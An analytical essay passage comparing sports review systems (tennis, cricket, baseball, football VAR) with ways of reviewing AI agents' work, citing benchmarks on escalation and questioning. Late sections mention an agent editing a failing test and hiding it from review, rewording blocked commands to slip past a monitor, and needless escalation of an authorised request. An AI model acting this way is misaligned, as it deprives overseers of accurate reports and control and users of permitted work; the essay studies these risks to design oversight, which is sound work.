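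Mather found no sign of this bias. The disagreement may come partly from the records each researcher used. Mather's data came from challenges, so it left out errors that the player and the line judge both made, while Whitney's team examined points whether or not anyone had complained. This can't be the whole explanation, because if both people saw the ball too far forward, the disputed balls should have clustered slightly inside the line, and tracking data could have revealed that. Whitney's observers judged by eye and had only 83 errors to work with.

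In tennis, a good ball wrongly called out hurts the player who hit it, who is at the far end of the court. The opponent may be standing two metres from the bounce but has just won the point, so has no reason to challenge. If most wrong calls are of this kind, the right to challenge usually falls to the player with the poorer view. Position seems to matter in practice. At the 2016 Australian Open, players challenged 1,037 shots and left 154,648 unchallenged, and the locations of the ball and the player were the best predictors of whether a challenge succeeded.

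### Cricket: knowing something the umpire does not

In cricket, batters' reviews succeed much more often than fielding sides' reviews, and Davis attributes most of the difference to one kind of decision. When a wicketkeeper catches the ball behind the batter, the umpire has to decide whether it brushed the bat. The batter generally knows, because they would have felt the contact. Reviews of these catches succeeded 40% of the time.

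Nobody has such private knowledge about leg before wicket (lbw), which made up about 74% of reviews. When the ball strikes the batter's leg, the umpire must judge whether it would otherwise have hit the stumps. Neither side can have seen the answer, because the leg interrupted the ball's path. Only 22% of lbw reviews succeeded. Davis notes that bowlers are often wrong about lbw even after loud appeals.

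The fielding side has a worse record than batters even though it has more people to consult. The bowler, wicketkeeper, captain and nearby fielders can confer, while a batter can ask only the partner at the other end. But the batter knew whether the ball had touched the bat, whereas the fielders had only a rough idea of its path. Part of the gap may also be due to fielding sides gambling more, since dismissing a good batter is valuable and a side with reviews to spare can reasonably request one that is unlikely to succeed.

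Jayaraman found that batters kept almost 57% of their reviews and fielding sides 37%, counting both successful reviews and those refunded because the lbw call was too close to overturn. The refunds therefore do not explain the gap in success rates.

### Baseball: the same pitch from three positions

A catcher crouches behind home plate with nearly the same view as the umpire and receives every pitch. A batter stands to one side and has a fraction of a second to decide whether to swing. The pitcher is about 60 feet away. Catchers succeed in 59% of their challenges, batters in 49% and pitchers in 40%.

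In Lee and colleagues' records, the fielding side contested a larger share of the clear errors than batters did, so catchers' higher success rate does not seem to come from asking only about obvious errors. The fielding side also lost a smaller share of its requests, whereas a side that merely asked more readily would lose a larger share. Together, these results suggest that the fielding side is better at telling right calls from wrong ones. Lee and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the two sides may also differ in when they consider a challenge and in how much they value a reversal.

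Minor-league data help show whether catchers challenge well because of their view or their expertise. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), the league's account of the 2025 trial in Triple-A, the level just below the majors, reports that catchers challenged less accurately when batting than players at any other fielding position. They had been expected to do well, because nobody should know the strike zone better. Catchers who were good at framing, the skill of receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, were no better than other catchers at choosing challenges. One minor-league season is thin evidence, but both results suggest that catchers' advantage when fielding comes mainly from where they crouch.

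The pitchers' 40% success rate is weaker evidence about their eyesight than it seems. Several managers told pitchers not to challenge at all, and by mid-June Baseball Reference had recorded only 92 challenges by pitchers out of 4,452. With so few cases, and no way of knowing what prompted each one, the rate can't show how well pitchers would do if they challenged as often as catchers.

A batter's personal stake also affects his challenges. Baseball Reference's counts imply that, up to mid-June, batters won 40% of their challenges with two strikes against them (278 of 700) and 51% of the rest. In Triple-A, batters challenged about 5% of the pitches they could challenge overall, but 20% when they had two strikes. The fielding side's rate rose from about 2% to 4% when a walk was one pitch away. The league's account suggests that a strikeout ruins one of a batter's three or four turns at bat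 that day, while a catcher moves on to the next hitter after a walk.

Some of this is sensible, because a third strike hurts a team more than a first. But the whole team shares the challenge, so a batter who uses it to save one turn at bat may leave a teammate without it. The same conflict would arise if a department's staff shared a small number of reviews of an agent's work.

### Wrong calls that nobody contested

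Lee and colleagues defined an opportunity as a called pitch on which the side that could object still had a challenge left. They counted 146,725 opportunities and 7,381 challenges, or about 5%. Most of the calls in the full set were correct, so the 5% rate alone does not show that teams were reluctant to challenge. To find errors that went unchallenged, they measured how far each pitch was from the edge of the official zone, on the side that would favour the objecting team, and grouped the pitches into 0.3-inch bands. The challenge rate rose as calls became more clearly wrong, but many clear errors still went unchallenged.

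The researchers then asked whether players were responding to the exact location of the pitch or to something cruder. They built two models to predict whether the system would overturn a call, one using the ball's exact position relative to the zone and the other using only information available to a player when deciding. They trained each model on earlier months and tested it on the next, so they never tested it on pitches used to train it.

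The challenge rate varied by only about six percentage points over the middle range of the first model's predictions, but by about 21 over the same range of the second model's. This is probably because exact geometry separates pitches that no player can tell apart, such as a strike that clips the zone by a tenth of an inch and a ball that misses it by a tenth.

Limited information is not the full explanation, though, because players let many calls stand even when the second model gave a challenge a high chance of success. A player might have agreed with the umpire, missed the error, or noticed it and decided to save the challenge, and the pitch records do not show which.

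Batters may get better at challenging with practice. From April to the first half of June, their challenges rose from 1.93 to 2.10 per game and their success rate from 45% to 51%, by Baseball Reference's count. If they had only become more willing to challenge, their success rate would have fallen. The rise is small enough to be chance, but it seems to have continued. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that batters did better in the playoffs than in the regular season. Playoff teams also have better hitters, so learning may not explain all of that improvement.

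Players in a challenge system get a verdict only on contested pitches, so they have little feedback to learn from. In South Korea, a machine rules on every pitch, and Lee and colleagues describe teams relaying the locations from the dugout by methods such as a numbered board of nine squares or a hand signal. The researchers suggest that more feedback of this kind could help American players judge which calls to contest, but they did not test this.

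### Unequal use of the right to ask

Tennis players in a match all get the same number of challenges, but they do not use them equally. University of Sussex's *Science uncovers the ins and outs of tennis line calls* (2008) mentions one player in the top ten who made seven challenges in 15 tournaments and another who made 52. The second may have played more matches, but Mather found that top players were no better than others at judging line calls, so such a large difference probably reflects temperament more than eyesight.

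*Win at All Costs or Lose Gracefully* found little difference between men and women across 331 men's and 149 women's matches. Both used similar shares of their available challenges, and the gap in success rates was not statistically significant. In each group, 17% of challenges were badly wrong, meaning they missed by more than 50 millimetres.

In tie-breaks, which decide the set, 34% of men's challenges were badly wrong, by contrast, compared with only 9% of women's. Women's challenges were also more likely to succeed in tie-breaks than at other times, while men's were less likely to. The study lists several possible explanations, including overconfidence, aversion to risk, and challenges made to interrupt an opponent or get a rest, but it cannot distinguish between them. It also includes few women's tie-breaks. The evidence on overall use is mixed too, since Tennis Abstract's analysis of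 later seasons found that men challenged more often than women and won more of their challenges.

The study's model is useful even if its explanations remain open. It adds feelings to the break-even rule. If *s* is the embarrassment of a failed request and *a* the satisfaction of a successful one, in the same units as the gain G and the option value L, the threshold becomes

(L + s) / (G + L + a + s).

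If G is 3, L is 1 and *a* is zero, a user who doesn't mind being wrong should ask for a review when the chance of success is above 25%. For a user to whom a failed request feels as bad as losing the review itself, *s* is 1 and the threshold is 40%. If both face doubtful actions whose chances of being wrong are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and neither runs out of reviews, the first user corrects 94% of the errors and the second 84%. But more of the second user's requests succeed, 70% compared with 63%.

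Reluctance can affect whole groups. In Jayaraman's cricket figures, New Zealand used less than 48% of the reviews they could have used, the lowest share of any team, and were the only side below half in both batting and fielding. Jayaraman suggests, half jokingly, that the reason is good manners. Differences in skill between teams are harder to show. Pakistan shared the lowest success rate, 23%, in Davis's earlier count, but had the highest among the established teams in 2017–2020, at 35%.

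In sport, differences in how readily players request review do limited harm, because the players are professionals who know the rules and can practise. Customers dealing with a company's AI agent may differ far more in confidence, free time and command of the language. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 500 refund claims from each of two groups. Customers in the first group contest 40% of these refusals and those in the second contest 20%, and the reviewer corrects every error it sees. After review, 300 wrong refusals remain in the first group and 400, a third more, in the second, even though the agent and the reviewer were equally accurate for both groups.

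The imbalance could then grow if the company improves the agent by studying successful complaints, because it would have twice as many examples from the first group as from the second. Similarly, in baseball, the fielding side had won 1,395 corrections by mid-June and batters had won 978. Umpires were therefore corrected more often for calling strikes balls than for calling balls strikes, regardless of which mistake they made more often.

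People can thus have an equal right to request review and still get very unequal protection. Whether that is unfair depends partly on why people don't request it. Some choose to let a small error go, but the right does little for those who never learn of the decision or who fear annoying the person in charge.

### Users, counterparties and other agents

The user of an AI agent resembles the cricket batter in having private knowledge, in this case of what they wanted. If a user asks for a Thursday flight and the agent books one for Wednesday, the user can see the error at once, but a reviewer who reads only the booking cannot. Users should be good at catching misunderstood instructions, wrong names and invented facts about their own lives.

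Users are in a much weaker position when the question, like an lbw decision, requires a prediction. They cannot tell from looking at the finished page whether a change to a program will fail under heavy traffic next month. A user may be sure and still be no better placed to judge than a bowler making a loud appeal. Such requests are worth encouraging only from people who have some way of checking.

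An agent's work also affects counterparties, the people and firms on the other side of a transaction. A supplier whose invoice the agent has rejected has the paperwork and a reason to object, so a right to request review could bring in good information at little expense. A supplier that the agent has paid twice may have equally good information but little reason to request review, like a tennis player who sees that an opponent's shot was wrongly called out. Requests from counterparties will therefore reveal underpayments much more reliably than overpayments.

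Another AI agent, acting for a user or a counterparty, could hold the right to request review instead. It could read all 400 steps of a task, which few people would do, and it would not stay silent out of embarrassment. Two of the findings from tennis are relevant to whether this would work.

A challenger helps only where its mistakes differ from the decision-maker's. Two agents built on the same model may misread a document in the same way, just as a player and a line judge may both see a ball land farther forward than it did. The second agent would then leave the error unchallenged, and the lack of a challenge would look like confirmation. A less capable checker that makes different mistakes could be more useful than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the first agent.

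Affected parties may also request review for tactical reasons. This seems to have been uncommon in tennis, since Mather's model explained most challenges without any gamesmanship. But tennis players have a reason to avoid absurd challenges, which are shown on a large screen in front of a crowd. Embarrassment would not deter a software agent rewarded for its client's gains. With only the terms of the review budget to restrain it, such an agent might contest every unfavourable decision, right or wrong.

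People may also request fewer reviews when they trust the decision-maker. Among the cricket umpires Davis compared, Asad Rauf attracted fewer than four reviews per Test, while S. Ravi attracted 6.5. Davis suggests that players may have respected Rauf's judgement. The share of reviewed decisions that changed was similar, at 23% and 26%, so players were not saving their reviews of Rauf for stronger cases. Rauf may have made fewer errors, or players may have let more of his errors go unchallenged. Similarly, if complaints about an AI agent decline over several months, the operator cannot tell from the decline alone whether the agent's work has improved or users have stopped checking it.

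An operator most needs to know what share of an agent's errors users notice during ordinary work, and that can't be estimated from the sporting figures. A batter knows to watch every pitch and gets an immediate, public call on it, whereas a user may return to a finished task with no reason to suspect any particular step. Batters contested 19–30% of calls that were wrong by one to three inches. As an estimate of how often users notice errors, that rate might be too low for a short email the user reads before sending and far too high for step 212 of a long task.

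Measuring that share would require a random audit. Researchers would also have to avoid telling users that an error was present, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. Users could mark actions they doubted even when they chose not to request a review. That would separate the errors they missed from those they noticed and let pass, which isn't possible with the baseball records. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Showing users the changed records instead of a one-line summary may help them notice more errors, but it will do little for those who already notice errors and find it awkward or slow to request a review.

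## Review requested by the agent itself

An agent can observe its own intermediate steps, so it can question actions that a user who sees only the finished work would miss. If the agent can tell which of its actions are doubtful, it can send those to the reviewer, and nobody else has to watch. This works only if the agent's doubts match its errors and it is willing to request review when it has doubts.

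### The umpire who asks for a replay

A cricket umpire has the same choice whenever a run-out is close. A batter running between the two ends of the pitch is out if a fielder breaks the wicket before the batter reaches a line on the ground, and the margin may be a few centimetres. The ECB's *Decision Review System* (2026), the current rules in England and Wales, lets the umpire send the decision to the third umpire without ruling on it first. Players may not ask for this, and trying to can count as dissent. But once it is clear that the umpire will not refer the decision, the players may use one of their own reviews on it.

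The ICC, cricket's world governing body, held its first comprehensive trial of replays for a wider range of decisions at the 2002 Champions Trophy in Colombo. It counted 57 consultations of the third umpire by umpires in 14 matches, averaging 58 seconds each.

| Decision | Referrals | Out | Not out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-out | 23 | 12 | 11 |
| Stumping | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Leg before wicket | 20 | 8 | 12 |
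| Catch | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Of the 23 referred run-outs, 12 were out and 11 were not out, a nearly even split that we would expect if umpires refer the ones they cannot call. All nine referred catches were not out, so an umpire who guessed "not out" every time would have been right. The counts do not include what the umpires would have decided without a replay, so we cannot tell how many referrals changed the outcome. The English rules avoid this problem for disputed catches by making the umpire signal an opinion, out or not out, before the replay starts. An operator could likewise require an agent to state what it would do before it requests a review.

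Umpires can also refer too much, because they lose little by referring a decision and a lot by making a visible mistake. Davis observed in *Statistics and the DRS* (2017) that on-field umpires by then seldom decided run-outs themselves. Davis expected nearly every lbw appeal to go to review too if umpires, rather than players, started those reviews.

In the first 25 rounds of 2016, referees in Australia's National Rugby League sent 41% of attempts to score a try to the video officials, and each review took an average of 65 seconds, according to the league's website (NRL, 2016). The video officials overturned 18% of live decisions, which seems to mean 18% of the decisions referred to them. If so, more than four in five referrals only confirmed the referee's original decision.

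Baseball allows a more direct comparison, because both teams and umpires can start a video review of plays other than balls and strikes. In 2025, 25.5% of the 149 reviews started by umpires led to an overturn, compared with 54.8% of the teams' 1,197 challenges, according to AP's *The Houston Astros were the most successful team in 2025 video review* (2025). The 2024 figures in theScore's *Team video review success rate rises to 53.7%* are similar, at 22.7% and 53.7%. Teams have a limited number of challenges and can look at a replay before using one, so they are probably more selective. The gap therefore doesn't show that umpires are poor judges of their own doubts. A low overturn rate is also acceptable when reviews take little time or effort.

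Rugby league has tried replacing some of these referrals with an automatic check. In a trial that NRL (2020) described, referees awarded tries they would otherwise have referred, and video officials checked them while the kicker prepared for the conversion that follows a try. Two trial games, with 23 tries in total, lasted 97 and 96 minutes, while a game under the normal rules, with eight referrals from 12 tries, lasted more than 110 minutes. Three games are little evidence, but the method suits any agent whose work has a natural pause before it takes effect. For example, if an agent's emails already wait ten minutes in an outbox, a reviewer can check them during that time without the agent having to stop and ask.

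### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, derived a rule for when an agent should ask. Let p be the chance that the agent's intended action is right, E the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)E. If it asks, the cost is c. It should therefore escalate when

c < (1 − p)E, or p < 1 − c/E.

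If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should request one whenever it is less than 75% sure that it is right. If an error costs 50 times as much, the threshold rises to 98%.

This rule assumes that the agent can ask as often as it likes. Suppose instead that it has a review budget with a refund. A review that changes the action leaves the budget intact, while one that confirms the action uses up a review and costs the option value L, calculated as for tennis and baseball. Confirmation happens with probability p, so the agent should now escalate when

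c + pL < (1 − p)E

pL + pE < E − c

p < (E − c)/(E + L).

With E = 4, c = 1 and L = 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 60%. For an agent that is 70% sure, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The expected loss from asking is 1 if reviews are unlimited, but 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 if the agent has to protect a budget, so it should ask only when reviews are unlimited. Without the refund, the loss from every request would be c + L, and the threshold would fall further, to 50%.

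An operator can apply the refund only if the agent proposes an action first, because a reviewer can't confirm or overturn a question about what to do. The refund could also lead an agent to propose an action it has identified as wrong in order to keep its budget, so the reviewer should watch for implausible proposals.

Both versions of the rule assume that the reviewer is always right and that the agent estimates p correctly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show what happens when the agent's estimate is wrong. An agent that overrates its chances by 20 percentage points behaves as if its threshold were 20 points lower, so with a correct threshold of 75% it acts on anything above 55%. If its true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this raises the total cost by 9%. Overrating them by 40 points raises the cost by 37%. Small mistakes in self-assessment add little to the total cost because they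 change only the decisions near the threshold, as was the case with tennis players' excess caution.

### How language models decide

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, two from each of four families, on four main sets of recorded cases. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each prompt included an accuracy signal, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human.

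The researchers compared cases with different signals to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they called its implicit threshold. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that, on the fitted line, they would escalate more than half of their predictions even at 100% accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not specify how harmful an error would be. But an operator who replaces one model with another could send reviewers far too many cases, or almost none, without changing any other setting.

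The researchers then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was higher than the true accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The measure is indirect, like inferring tennis players' caution from their success rates, and it assumes that a model uses its own estimate as it would a stated percentage. An accurate average can also conceal large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on one type of loan case and as much as 27 points too high on one type of comment.

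In a further test, the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a review, so a model should have acted only when it was more than 75% confident of being right. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0% of the time. Telling it the penalties raised this only to 63.9%, and letting it reason at length left it at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1% with both.

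Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

That result assumes someone can tell the agent how often it is right in similar cases. Without that information, the fine-tuned model was right about 84% of the time across all cost ratios, and only 48–68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a review. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A hotel chain can calculate the real figure from thousands of past bookings, but an agent about to restructure one company's billing code has no such record. The operator could build one only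 by checking a sample of the agent's earlier work, including actions the agent never flagged.

Newer models have the same difficulty on longer tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could usually notice the gaps only after starting work, and it could ask a simulated colleague about them. With all the information supplied, the four models tested completed 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, the best model completed fewer than 40% of the database tasks and about 10% of the programming tasks.

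The table gives the share of gaps each model asked about and the share of its questions that addressed a real gap.

| Model | Database: gaps asked about | Database: useful questions | Programming: gaps asked about | Programming: useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
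| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The share of useful questions is similar to an overturn rate and misleads in the same way. On the database tasks, 54.3% of questions were useful for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus asked about nearly three times as many of the gaps in the instructions. Every task in the benchmark had gaps, so the figures don't show how often these models would ask questions when the instructions are complete.

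Agents also tend to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how three models handled 100 office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through. By then, many earlier steps might depend on a wrong guess.

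More recent models still ask rarely. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks on websites, with simulated users who phrased the instructions in their own words and sometimes left out requirements. Each agent could ask up to five questions per task. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8% and the others in under 5%. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted. A larger question budget would have made little difference, because the agents left most of theirs unused. Making GPT-6 Astra ask a question was not enough to restore its performance, so asking too rarely was not the only problem.

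Some systems also request review when they don't need it. In an example from *DiscernBench* (2026), three specialist agents advised a fourth on a routine, authorised request for library materials. Two recommended helping, but the third wanted review at a higher level because the topic was related to security, and the fourth agent escalated. One example doesn't show how common this is, but a reviewer with a long queue of such requests would have less time for the doubtful ones.

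### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Benchmark tasks contain deliberate gaps, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the blog of the software vendor Cosmic. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.

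People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in, which resembles the change from a line judge calling every ball to a player who can challenge a call.

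Claude's reasons for stopping were mixed:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in missing context | 32% |
| To ask for test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Work was stuck, too slow or going too far | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
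| To request credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In about a third of the stops, Claude needed information or access from the user, which is different from doubting a decision. The interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections are more revealing, because in at least some of them Claude could have asked first and did not. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted for this reason in about 3% of turns.

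These figures do not show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode in which Claude presents a plan first, may have affected the count. Claude itself also classified the reasons. To measure the questions' value, Anthropic would need to know what Claude would have done without an answer and how often the answer changed what Claude did.

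### Errors the agent will not report

The main objection to self-referral is that an agent will not request review of an error it has not noticed, or one it gains from. For example, in a cricket match in December 2019, the umpire Shaun George had a side-on view of a run-out attempt, judged that India's Ravindra Jadeja was safe and did not refer the decision. Replays showed that Jadeja was out. In *Jadeja run-out*, Gollapudi (2019) reports that the third umpire, Rod Tucker, saw the replays and asked George over the radio to refer the decision because it was "tight".

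Many of the agents' errors look like George's. In 59.9% of the cases where agents lost points in Li and colleagues' tests, they had acted on what the user asked for but got it wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. If an agent overrated its chance of success by 55 percentage points on every action, a correct threshold of 75% would in effect become 20%, and the agent would act on nearly everything.

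An agent may also have an incentive to avoid review. An umpire has no stake in whether the batter is out, but training may have rewarded an agent for every task that appeared complete. If the agent makes a failing test pass by editing the test, it may correctly estimate that a reviewer would object, and say nothing for that reason. Better self-assessment doesn't solve this problem, and the experiments on hotel bookings and missing information do not test for it, because the models in them had nothing to hide.

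One reply is to reward useful requests. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a score that combined the share of gaps it asked about with the share of its questions that were useful. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. An agent can't easily inflate the score by asking about everything, since one that covers four of five gaps scores only 14.5% if just 8% of its questions are useful.

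Trinh and colleagues could give this reward because they had created the gaps and knew which questions to look for. Their score also counts every gap equally, but the cost rule would favour a question about a database deletion over one about a default setting. Rewarding questions about missing instructions gives an agent no reason to admit a shortcut, especially if it expects to be penalised for what the review finds.

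Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a similar method, in which training scenarios put Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforce its choice to pause. Claude asks twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simpler ones, which the company offers as a sign of the training's effect. That may be right, but a model without this training might also ask more on harder tasks, so the training's effect remains unmeasured.

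Another option is to have a separate assessor estimate the uncertainty, rather than the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate success estimates when they told the assessor to look for bugs. Estimates made before the agent started also tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, though not always by a significant margin. This may be because a model is more likely to judge a finished solution correct if it could have produced that solution itself.

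In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) found that a continuously updated estimate of whether a small coding model would succeed became more accurate as the model wrote its answer. Handing the work to a larger model partway through also worked better, at equal cost, than waiting until the answer was complete to decide whether to hand it over. Both results concern particular models and methods, so an operator would have to test which estimate works best for a given agent.

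Separate estimates still fail on errors that both models rate as correct. In a mathematical analysis, Shaikh identifies confident wrong predictions as the main limit on the method, because a system that hands over only doubtful work never hands them over. A separate assessor does help with the problem of the working agent's motives, but only if its score sends actions to review automatically, which means the agent no longer chooses what to escalate.

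Outside checks can also catch errors made with confidence. Tucker needed no sign of doubt from George, and the English rules require the third umpire to check certain no-balls that the on-field umpire has not called. Rugby league's video officials overturned 5.5% of the tries that referees awarded on the field, according to a 2025 report by CODE Sports. Such checks require someone with the time and evidence to do them. For an agent, they would include random checks on actions that nobody flagged.

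Cricket also lets players challenge a run-out that the umpire chose not to refer. This safeguard works because the players can see the umpire make that choice. A user rarely knows that an agent considered asking for review and went ahead anyway. If the agent had to log each of these occasions, along with how likely it thought it was to be right, the user could check the ones where it was least confident. The log would omit any errors the agent never suspected.

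### Appeals against a monitor's block

An agent can also ask for review of a decision it did not make, for example by appealing to a human when a monitor blocks its action. It is then in the same position as a player challenging an umpire's call. It is seeking a reversal, so it has no reason to stay silent. Like a batter who felt the ball touch the bat, it may have information that the decision-maker lacks, such as having created the directory it is trying to delete. The appeal also has a definite result, because the reviewer either lifts the block or leaves it in place. In self-referral, the agent's request "succeeds" only if its own decision was wrong.

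The break-even rule for players therefore applies almost unchanged. Suppose a wrong block causes 20 minutes of extra work, an appeal takes five minutes of a reviewer's time, and having one fewer appeal left loses the agent five minutes through missed opportunities. With a refund for successful appeals, the agent should appeal when the chance that the block is wrong exceeds (5 + 5)/(20 + 5), or 40%. An agent that ignored the reviewer's time would appeal above 5/25, or 20%.

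A cricketer requesting a review under the ECB rules has little opportunity to argue. The player makes a T sign with the forearms within 15 seconds of the ball becoming dead, and the third umpire looks at the evidence. But an agent can write a persuasive page in defence of a harmful command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that an escalation give the outcome at stake, the supporting evidence, the available options and the reason automation cannot decide. It also recommends getting the reviewer's independent judgement before revealing what the agent suggests. In the directory example, the agent should support its claim that deletion is safe with a record the reviewer can check, showing who created the directory and when.

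Designs differ on what the agent does while it waits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suspends the agent until a human, a more authorised agent or an outside process responds. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the blocked action with its full context and lets the agent do other work. If the approver agrees, the system resumes from where it stopped. If not, the agent receives the approver's reasons.

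The saved copy prevents an agent from getting approval for one command and then running another. Other things can still change during the review, so a directory that was safe to delete at noon may contain someone's new files by two o'clock. The system should therefore check again just before any destructive action. The agent should also put off any task that depends on the reviewer's answer until that answer arrives.

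Appeals can help the operator improve the monitor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises comparing human verdicts with the monitor's decisions separately for each level of risk and each version of the monitor. If reviewers lift most blocks on temporary files but few on payments, the operator can relax the rule for temporary files and keep the one for payments. An overall success rate for appeals would hide that difference.

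Unlike a tennis player, who cannot replay the point after a failed appeal, a blocked agent can reword its command and try again until the monitor lets it through. Retrying doesn't use an appeal, so an agent with none left has even more reason to do it. The operator should therefore count repeated attempts at the same blocked action against the agent's appeal budget or send them directly to the reviewer.

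## Review chosen by the overseer

Users and agents can ask for review only of errors they have noticed and want corrected. The organisation responsible for the agent can avoid both limits by checking everything briefly and choosing which cases to review in full. Association football's video assistant referee (VAR) has worked this way for almost a decade, and some systems for overseeing AI agents now use a monitor that is cheap to run to do the same.

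### A quick check, then a full review

The VAR often checks a goal, penalty or red-card incident while play continues, and usually finds nothing to change. If the VAR recommends a review, the referee can take the VAR's word on a question of fact, such as whether a player was offside, but normally watches the replay on a monitor beside the pitch when the question is one of judgement, such as how hard a tackle was. In both cases, the referee who made the original decision also reviews it.

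Spitz and colleagues measured both stages in *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2020), which covered 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks, about 4.4 per match, with a median length of 22 seconds. These led to 795 reviews, or one for every 12 checks. The referee used the monitor in 534 reviews, about one every four matches, and these took a median of 62 seconds. In the other 261, the referee relied on the VAR, and the median was 15 seconds.

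Referees' first decisions were right 92.1% of the time, and the final decisions were right 98.3% of the time. VAR therefore cut the error rate by almost four-fifths, from 7.9% to 1.7%. If these percentages apply to all 9,732 checks, the 795 reviews corrected a net total of about 600 errors, which is far more corrections per review than tennis or baseball players get per challenge.

IFAB, which writes the VAR protocol, helped fund the study. The accuracy figures also leave out errors that VAR is not allowed to correct. Referees who know a VAR is watching may also decide differently from referees who work alone.

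Italian football produced similar figures in VAR's first season. The national federation, FIGC, counted 2,023 checks and 117 changed decisions in 397 matches. It put the error rate at 0.89% with VAR and 5.78% without it. The second figure is 117 divided by 2,023, so the federation seems to have treated every change as a corrected error and left out the errors that VAR missed. If the remaining errors, about 18, were all referees' mistakes that VAR failed to correct, the rate without VAR would have been nearer 6.7%.

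### The errors VAR leaves

Since the 2022–23 season, the Premier League, England's top division, has had a panel that reviews the decisions of both referees and VAR. As the Premier League explained in August 2026, three of the panel's five members are former players or coaches, one represents the league and one the referees' organisation. They vote on whether the referee was right and, if not, whether the error was clear enough for VAR to intervene. The panel also considers incidents in which VAR did not intervene, so its verdicts include errors that VAR missed.

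BBC Sport obtained the panel's verdicts for 2025–26, and Adom Online republished its count:

| Season | Decisions changed | Missed interventions | Wrong interventions | Advice wrongly rejected by referee | Total VAR errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 116 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 38 |
| 2023–24 | 110 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| 2024–25 | 108 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| 2025–26 | 105 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

In 2025–26, the panel disagreed with three of VAR's 105 changes. If the other 102 corrected real errors, VAR fixed 102 of the 124 errors that met its threshold, or 82%. The panel found another 29 errors that it thought VAR was right to leave alone. If those are included, VAR fixed 67% of errors. Baseball's challenge system corrected about one in five wrong calls.

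The comparison with baseball is rough, because cameras measure a strike zone to a fraction of an inch while the football panel votes on matters of opinion. Eight of the 20 missed interventions depended on a single vote, so the rise in VAR errors from 18 to 25 may not mean that VARs did worse. Inside World Football's *Premier League says 13 VAR errors so far this season* reports that the league's own accuracy figure for key incidents was 96.4% in February 2025, up from 95.7% a year earlier. The 2025 figure is lower than the 98.3% in the international study, but the two may define an error differently.

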